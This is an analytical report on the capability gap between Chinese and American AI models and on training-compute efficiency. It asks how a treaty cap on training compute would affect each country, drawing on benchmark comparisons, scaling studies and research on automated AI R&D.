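DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released within the previous few months. V4-Pro had the best results of the four in competitive programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90.1%, against 91.3% to 94.3% for the American models. It was well behind on some harder tests, such as the mathematics benchmark Apex, where it scored 38% and Gemini scored 61%. DeepSeek concluded that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

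CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag at about eight months. It tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, having committed to its overall set of tests beforehand. V4-Pro matched the best American models on public mathematics problems but trailed Opus 4.6 on two tests that were not public. It scored 44% to Opus's 60% on translating software from one programming language to another, and 46% to 63% on a set of abstract puzzles.

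CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as V4, scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task V4-Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

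CAISI, as a US agency, and DeepSeek, which chooses which benchmarks to publish, both have an interest in how the comparison turns out. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result before drawing conclusions. The non-public tests are the better guide to general ability, because a developer can't tune a model to questions it hasn't seen.

Epoch AI's index covers more models over a longer period. It uses the same family of methods, but works with whole benchmarks where CAISI works with single questions:

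expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability number. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all known scores. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough other models link those benchmarks. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 is at 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 is at 150.

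By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

How much K3 narrowed the gap depends on the tests. Moonshot compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Fable's predecessor Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat Opus on 30 of the 35 published benchmarks, Sol on 19 and Fable on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter analysis. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 still trailed Fable and Sol overall. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm whose index leans toward everyday coding and office tasks. K3 scored 57.1 on that index, just below Sol's 58.9 and Fable's 59.9.

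*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* measures the gap on both kinds of score by how long ago American models first reached K3's level. The gap is about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale, though the Epoch figure uses the newsletter's own preliminary score for K3, calculated from few results. One reason for the difference is that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and hardly any tested serious mathematics. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

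By late November the outlook for Chinese laboratories had worsened. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that their lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
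| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro, reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | K3, Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | K3, Epoch AI's scale | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### From a capability gap to an efficiency estimate

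To compare how efficiently American and Chinese laboratories train models, we need to compare the compute that went into two particular models of known ability. People usually compare national totals instead. They conclude that Chinese laboratories must get far more out of each chip, because the United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, yet its models are only about seven months ahead. But those totals cover all the chips in each country, most of which had nothing to do with training the models in question, and a company that doubles its data centers to serve more customers does not become half as efficient at training.

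V4-Pro and GPT-5 make a suitable pair, because CAISI found them about equally capable. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before V4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and labels the figure speculative. The ratio of training compute is

6.6 × 10^25 / 9.7 × 10^24 ≈ 6.8

Some of this is simply the passage of time. If methods everywhere improve threefold a year, then after eight months a laboratory needs less compute for the same result by a factor of

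3^(8/12) ≈ 2.1

On these figures, DeepSeek was roughly three times (6.8 divided by 2.1) as efficient as OpenAI would have been if OpenAI's methods had improved at the usual rate. This is better evidence for a Chinese advantage than anything from V3. It is also close to the efficiency of 3 in the ten-to-one example, where the compute-poor country takes the lead under a tight common cap.

However, this result is sensitive to the assumed rate of progress, and MIRI noted that newer data suggest a rate well above threefold a year. At tenfold a year, eight months of progress would explain a factor of 4.6 and leave only a factor of 1.5 unexplained. Methods would have to improve almost eighteenfold a year for DeepSeek to have no advantage. That rate is high, but the estimate for GPT-5 could also be off by a factor of two or more.

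The two totals may not cover the same work either. V4-Pro's figure of 9.7 × 10^24 includes only its main training run. It leaves out the next stage, in which DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. It also leaves out any compute that American companies used on models whose outputs DeepSeek may have trained on.

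GPT-5 may also be a poor stand-in for American methods in general. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times as much as GPT-5, but it scored slightly lower on the index. Both compute estimates are speculative, but if they are roughly right, the two American companies differed more in efficiency than DeepSeek and OpenAI do. Comparing V4 with Grok 4 would make Chinese methods look far more efficient, mostly because xAI used so much compute.

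The estimated gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. V4-Pro looks about as good as American models that were two months old on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, and as good as models that were eight months old on CAISI's. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that six-month difference amounts to a factor of 1.7. A laboratory that is unusually good at the skills popular benchmarks test would appear more efficient than it is. A laboratory whose model uses more compute on each answer would too, since evaluators usually run models at their highest effort. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, found K3 "very token hungry".

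Another check is to compare the scores of models trained with similar compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI puts their compute at 4.9 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It rates these estimates "confident" and "likely", because both models are open enough for outsiders to work out their size. The Chinese model scored 145.3 on the index and the American one 139.6.

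Converting those 5.6 points into an efficiency advantage requires an estimate of how many points each doubling of effective compute adds. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out about 13 and a half months later. In that time, training compute rose 2.4-fold by Epoch AI's estimates, and threefold annual algorithmic progress would have made each operation 3.4 times as effective. Together, these would have increased effective compute about 8-fold, or three doublings, which implies roughly 6.5 points per doubling. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, 5.6 points correspond to an efficiency advantage of about 1.8-fold.

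Even this modest figure may be an artifact. Alibaba released an earlier version of the same Qwen model in April 2025, which scored 139.4, no better than gpt-oss. The July version scored six points higher, but Epoch AI lists both versions at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole Chinese lead in this comparison could therefore come from training that the estimate leaves out. OpenAI also had a stronger small model than gpt-oss. GPT-5 mini, released two days later, scored 144.2, almost as high as the July Qwen model, though its training compute is undisclosed.

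These comparisons suggest that the best Chinese laboratories are between one and about three times as efficient as OpenAI. With an efficiency of 1.8, the compute-poor country in the example would trail by 5.6 to 1 without a cap but lead by 1.8 to 1 under a common cap of 1 unit. The estimate of 0.6 for V3, which put China behind even under the cap, looks too low for 2026, but nobody has shown by how much.

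### Chips that nobody counted

The FLOP estimate for V4 depends little on which chips DeepSeek used, since it is calculated from parameters and tokens. But the chips do affect any claim about how much DeepSeek achieved with limited hardware. V3's technical report gave the type and number of chips. V4's does not, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation that cannot legally be sold to China.

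K3's training compute is less clear, because without a token count the hardware is one of the few clues to it. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips rented from Alibaba. Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s. Alibaba disputed the type of chip but not the deal. The White House says Moonshot also had access to Blackwells in Southeast Asia.

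An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so MIRI's figures for the H100 give a rough idea of what such a cluster can do. At half the speed MIRI assumes, 20,000 chips would complete a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in under a month. In three months they could perform almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. K3's main training run is unlikely to have been that large, because a run of that size would have required over 120 trillion tokens. But Moonshot also needed compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and discarded runs, which could have taken up much of the cluster's time.

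Undercounting China's chips makes Chinese methods look more efficient than they are. If China appears to have a ninth of America's compute but has a sixth, any efficiency estimate based on the national ratio is 50% too high. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, noted after K3's release that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. If a treaty left out these rented chips, China's low total would look like evidence of efficiency.

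### Two readings of Kimi K3

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* drew the boldest conclusion from K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports a subtler argument from Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind. She argues that export controls and the huge American investments in data centers both assume that computing power determines capability. She thinks K3 casts doubt on this assumption, because a small laboratory with good judgment can reduce the compute a frontier model requires, even if it can't serve the model to many users. SemiAnalysis had written days earlier that Chinese laboratories were too short of compute to reach the frontier, but Patel now agreed that talent and research had made up for much of the deficit.

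Moonshot's own numbers are evidence against this reading. If K3 trained on at least as many tokens as K2, it used at least 3.3 times as much training compute, which is at least 1.7 doublings. The 2.5-fold gain in efficiency is only 1.3 doublings, so more than half of K3's advance over K2 came from using more compute. Moonshot seems to agree. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that developers of open models have neglected the size of their training runs and will fall further behind the best closed models unless they increase it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as K3. If so, K3's wins over Opus are weak evidence that efficiency can make up for a lack of compute.

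Others think the real gap may be growing, including Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. McGuire wrote in April that American companies were using AI to develop its successors faster, which could widen their lead. Public comparisons may also understate the American lead, since they cover only released models and American companies were probably holding back stronger ones. McGuire judged that Chinese laboratories were largely keeping pace with the efficiency improvements that American ones make in private.

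McGuire was defending export controls, which he credits with the American lead of about seven months. If he is right about that, and right that American and Chinese methods are similar, a common cap would remove most of the lead even if China had no advantage in efficiency.

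## Studies of whether efficiency gains need large compute

The evidence for any efficiency advantage Chinese laboratories have in 2026 comes from large training runs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took almost 10^25 FLOP, about ten times what MIRI's draft would allow. If DeepSeek's methods save the same share of compute on a run a tenth that size, a cap would leave its advantage intact. But some methods save a larger share on larger runs, and for those a cap would reduce efficiency as well as compute. The basic formula for the effect of a cap omits this possibility.

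The relevant experiments are far smaller than the training runs a treaty would limit, and they deal almost entirely with pre-training. None compares Chinese methods with American ones.

### LSTMs, Transformers and Chinchilla

Ho and colleagues, whose threefold annual rate MIRI uses, estimated that better algorithms reduced the FLOP needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They took a small modern model, put back older versions of its components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the components and the biggest design change of the period made the model only 7.9 times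 as efficient as its predecessor, whereas multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7 times.

That ancestor was the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The Transformer, which replaced it, relates each token directly to all the earlier ones, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

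error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid on this text. The exponent α, which measures how fast the rest of the error falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer.

Because the Transformer's scaling curve is steeper, its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's relative efficiency therefore rises as C^0.39, or about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The paper's estimate of the gain is 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023.

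The other change whose benefit grew with scale corrected a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Under the formulas in the Gundlach paper, a developer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens if it followed Kaplan, and one with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens if it followed Chinchilla. The Chinchilla-style developer could match the other's performance with 3.7 times less compute. At around 10^20 FLOP, the two rules perform about equally well.

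Everything else in the reconstruction adds a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, since log(352 × 3.7) is 88% of log(3,360). (An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and got 91%, the figure that *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* quotes.)

The study's weak point is its extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates its curves over about five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The estimate is also sensitive to the slopes. In the study's own sensitivity test, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between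 the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain in every case, so that qualitative result is more robust than the 88% figure.

The study also did not test mixtures of experts, the one technique in DeepSeek's V3 that clearly lowered training FLOP. Instead, it took a constant twofold gain from earlier literature. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that this is too low. It cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The papers disagree widely about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps growing with compute. If they are right about that, the saving from mixtures of experts, the best-documented Chinese one, would shrink under a tight cap.

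### The cost of a cap when efficiency depends on compute

Suppose that a country's efficiency is a·C^s, where a reflects its general skill and s measures how strongly its methods depend on scale. Effective compute is then a·C^(1+s), and the logarithmic rule for capability becomes

capability = k·log a + k(1 + s)·log C

A cap of K changes C but not a, so general skill cancels as before, and the cost of the cap is

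k(1 + s)·log(C/K)

For the move from LSTMs to Transformers, s is 0.39. For the improvements to Transformers since 2017 it is much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt an early Transformer and found an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one, which implies an s of only about 0.05. In the running example, where the rich country has 10 units of compute and the poor country has 1, the costs in doublings are:

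| Cap (units) | Side | s = 0 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rich | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 1 | Poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Rich | 4.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | Poor | 1 | 1.05 | 1.4 |

Scale-dependent methods increase both countries' losses under a cap, measured in doublings of effective compute, by the same proportion. The rich country has more doublings to lose, so the gap between the two losses grows. At an s of 0.39, the rich country's lead in effective compute is also larger than its lead in chips. If both countries use the same methods, ten times the compute gives it 10^1.39, or almost 25 times, the effective compute. A common cap of 1 unit eliminates that lead.

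This effect is easy to count twice. If k is measured from how today's Transformers improve with compute, it already includes their steep slope, so s should be set to zero for the methods now in use. The extra term corrects estimates that split progress into compute growth and algorithmic improvement and wrongly assume that a cap would stop only the compute growth. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With an s of 0.39, that growth alone would raise measured efficiency 1.7-fold a year (4.1^0.39). If efficiency appears to improve threefold a year, only the remaining factor of about 1.7 would continue once compute stopped growing.

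Scale dependence also limits how much the compute-poor country can gain from better algorithms. Under the basic formula, a threefold efficiency advantage gave that country a lead of 3 to 1 at every cap of 1 unit or below. Suppose instead that the whole advantage comes from one method that the rival lacks, and that the method's benefit grows with compute as C^0.39. The lead is still 3 to 1 at a cap of 1, but it falls to 2.3 to 1 at a cap of 0.5 and 1.2 to 1 at a cap of 0.1, so a tight enough cap would make the two countries nearly equal.

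Whether this describes China depends on where its efficiency comes from. Clean data and good training recipes may not need scale at all.

### Gains at a fixed amount of compute

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from published models, whose training compute grew over the period studied. This makes it hard to separate the effect of new ideas from that of old ideas that work better at larger scale. A government that wants to know how quickly a cap will become outdated needs the rate of progress at fixed compute, which seems to be lower.

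Epoch AI has collected the usual estimates of efficiency gains, with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year and error bars that run from almost no progress to several hundredfold. The best guess given there is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and unlike most estimates it includes post-training. Using the earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled every 13 months between 2017 and 2025 with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from the one-time switch to Transformers, so the rate since then must have been even lower.

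*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, measured the later period directly. It used one public model recipe and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Models were trained on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better recipes were equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute, and six years of better data to a 12-fold increase. The experiment found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, but moving from the oldest pair to the newest gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the product of the two factors.

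| Source | What it covers | Compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023 | Growing | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including later training stages | Growing | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known changes, 2012–2023 | Growing | 2.1 |
| Forethought | Known changes, 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | Fixed at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 |

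The February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view from the literature. It estimates that gains from core algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer, are probably less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. This is a guess by a writer who reports no experience training language models, but it fits the factor of 3.7 for model recipes quite well.

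A cap would last longer if efficiency improved more slowly. In the earlier example, where the dangerous level is 2 units of effective compute and efficiency triples each year, a cap of 0.5 units delays the poor country by about three months and the rich one by 15. If efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, the delays are about five months and 26 months. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than MIRI assumed, and that there is less need to back it up with bans on algorithmic research.

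I would not lean on this too much, because the low rates come from tiny models and leave out a great deal.

These rates exclude reinforcement learning, synthetic data and text that companies pay experts to write. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year even though training compute didn't grow much, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale.

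Some improvements even lose value with scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided past innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which pay off mainly in large models. They then trained small versions of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model with 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. The gain is the number of steps the plain model took, divided by the number the altered model needed to reach the same error:

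| Change | Authors' class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps internal signals in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the distance between tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when answering) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
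| Sparse attention (skips part of the earlier text) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

As expected, the compute-dependent changes harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one, but the experiment never reached a size at which they helped. The supposedly independent changes fit the classification less well, because their combined gain fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain fell by the same amount at the next doubling, none would be left. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and training ran for only 50,000 of the 600,000 steps that full training would take. Still, if s is negative for methods like these, they are most useful to a developer who has to train at small scale.

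FlashAttention changes how a chip moves data but does the same arithmetic. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without saving any FLOP, so it would help under a cap on chips but not under a cap on operations. Mixtures of experts were too demanding to test in the experiment. The paper classes them as compute-dependent, with the largest benefits above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold still below MIRI's limit for a single run.

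Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but not stop it. They were considering export controls, and their main example was V3. Under a common cap, their conclusion also applies to American laboratories.

### What past discoveries cost

A method may take very little compute to discover even if it needs a lot to be useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute discovery takes. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

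He then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under various caps on either the total operations a developer may use in a given period or the hardware it may own. Both kinds of cap are stricter than a limit on single runs. Even so, about half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and a short test is enough to check them.

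Barnett counts every innovation equally, but by Gundlach's accounting a couple of them matter far more than the rest. The most valuable, the Transformer, took little compute to find. The original experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and the design became more valuable as others scaled it up. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected an error in the Kaplan rule, took much more. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, finding that error required a series of very large training runs, but the error also made little difference until runs were very large. A cap that prevented such a discovery would do its members little harm while it lasted.

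Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and median hardware would reach about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. MIRI's limit for a single run is also 10^24 FLOP, but the projected median is the total for all the runs in a paper, so the typical discovery would still be legal under the draft. However, many of the experiments would exceed 10^22 FLOP and need approval in advance.

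The actual compute used was higher than Barnett's totals, which leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Such tests can take a lot of compute; DeepSeek's check of 8-bit arithmetic used around 3 × 10^23 FLOP. But researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. A common cap at the same level would be unlikely to stop that progress in either country.

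### Who could run more experiments

The last training run takes up surprisingly little of a laboratory's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI's estimated spending in 2024 with figures that two Chinese developers disclosed when they went public:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
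| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the shares of FLOP may differ. The figures also cover somewhat different periods, and MiniMax's depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. More recent evidence suggests that research still accounts for most compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

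A cap on the size of single training runs would leave almost all of this research unaffected. By these figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs, 24 times as much as Zhipu AI and 41 times as much as MiniMax. A smaller final run would also free some compute for more experiments. A cap on total compute stock would reduce the compute-rich side's research along with its other uses of compute.

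How much slower its research would then become depends on whether good researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from the wages, staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They combined research compute K and labor L in a standard economic formula:

research effort = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

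The weight γ represents the importance of compute, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. When σ is above 1, they substitute for each other fairly well.

Their simpler model gave a σ of 2.58. With that value and equal weights on compute and labor, a laboratory that lost 90% of its research compute but kept its staff would retain 46% of its research effort. A laboratory with ten times its rival's compute and the same staff would have 4.6 times the effort. With 3.5 times the compute, it would have 2.1 times the effort, close to the factor of 1.9 that Parrack estimated.

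Their other model assumes that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. It replaces K with research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, and it gave a σ of about zero, which implies that no amount of talent could replace a missing experiment. But a cap need not reduce the number of near-frontier experiments, because it also shrinks the frontier run. If a limit on total stock cuts both research compute and the largest run tenfold, a laboratory can do as many of these experiments as before. If a limit on single runs cuts only the largest run tenfold, the laboratory can do ten times as many, though it would need more researchers to benefit.

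So neither model implies that the rich side's research would slow tenfold under a tenfold cut in compute. The data, only 27 yearly observations, can't settle which model is better. They also lack real figures for research compute, which is assumed to be a third of training compute in every year. Denain and Wu's numbers for OpenAI suggest a far higher ratio. The assumption would bias the result if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant at a different level.

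If the two countries had equal stocks of compute, the one with more good researchers or better starting knowledge would therefore innovate faster, and these studies give no reason to assume this would be China. If the cap applied only to single runs, the United States would keep a large advantage in finding new methods, including ones suited to small runs.

### Automated research under a cap

This comparison assumes that the researchers are people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

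Whether such research would speed itself up depends partly on the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, better AI researchers improve their successors fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, if research were fully automated and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A fixed cap on run size would then become outdated much sooner than historical rates suggest.

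A lack of compute might prevent such an explosion, however, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that it is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models. Extrapolating from small experiments might avoid the problem, and AI researchers could get better at it. Epoch AI adds that the usual estimates of r count gains from larger training runs as researchers' work. A cap would stop those gains, so r would be lower than estimated, by an unknown amount.

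*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate bottlenecks. A cap on single runs restricts only training. If AI does all the research, a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many experiments and AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies research effort by ten, compared with 4.6 when the human staff stays the same. Duplicated work would reduce the benefit, but a cap on single runs still favors the compute-rich side more when AI does the research than when people do.

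Under a cap on total compute stock, by contrast, a country that needs less compute to run its models can run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of AI researchers as algorithmic efficiency times the compute available for running them, divided by the compute that each one needs. With equal stocks, a country whose models needed a third as much compute to run could therefore run three times as many. DeepSeek's compute savings on long texts would help under this kind of cap, although they did little to reduce its training FLOP.

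Automated research does not yet use most of the compute, even at a leading laboratory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's AI research compute in one week of July 2026. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

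## Distillation and copying: how efficiency spreads between rivals

A better method, whether people or AI systems find it, gives a country an advantage only until its rival starts using it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modeled how such improvements spread among developers with different amounts of compute. They measure efficiency per dollar, which also includes gains from cheaper chips. For example, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Their reasoning applies equally well to efficiency per FLOP.

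### Access and performance effects

Algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance developers can get from the same compute (the performance effect), which helps all of them, including those already ahead.

Suppose the rich country has 10 units of compute, the poor one has 1, and both adopt a method that triples their efficiency from 1 to 3. The poor country's effective compute rises from 1 to 3 and the rich country's from 10 to 30, so the ratio between them is still ten to one. The poor country passes a level of 2, which was previously out of its reach. The rich country passed that level long ago, but it may now find capabilities that nobody has had before.

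Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread over time, while the developers with the most compute keep discovering new ones first. They make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then better methods have helped latecomers much more than leaders. An equal cap on each country's total compute creates another exception. If a rich country and a poor one are each limited to 1 unit of compute and both adopt a method that triples its efficiency, each ends up with the equivalent of 3 units. The rich country gains no more than the poor one because it has no extra compute to apply the method to.

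This assumes that both countries get the method. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, algorithms and data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that advances at the leading companies now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees changing jobs.

### Inventing and copying methods

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. These developers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

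Compute-poor laboratories have some advantages in inventing more efficient methods. They need the savings more, and they lose less compute when a risky idea fails. But compute-rich laboratories can run more experiments and pay their staff more. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore thinks it more likely that compute-rich laboratories invent faster.

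That record may owe more to people than to chips, since the Transformer took very little compute to find. If so, a common cap would leave much of the American research advantage intact.

Rivals can copy an advance quickly, and knowing that it can be done is a large part of what helps them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI reports that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, with roughly half the training compute. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute.

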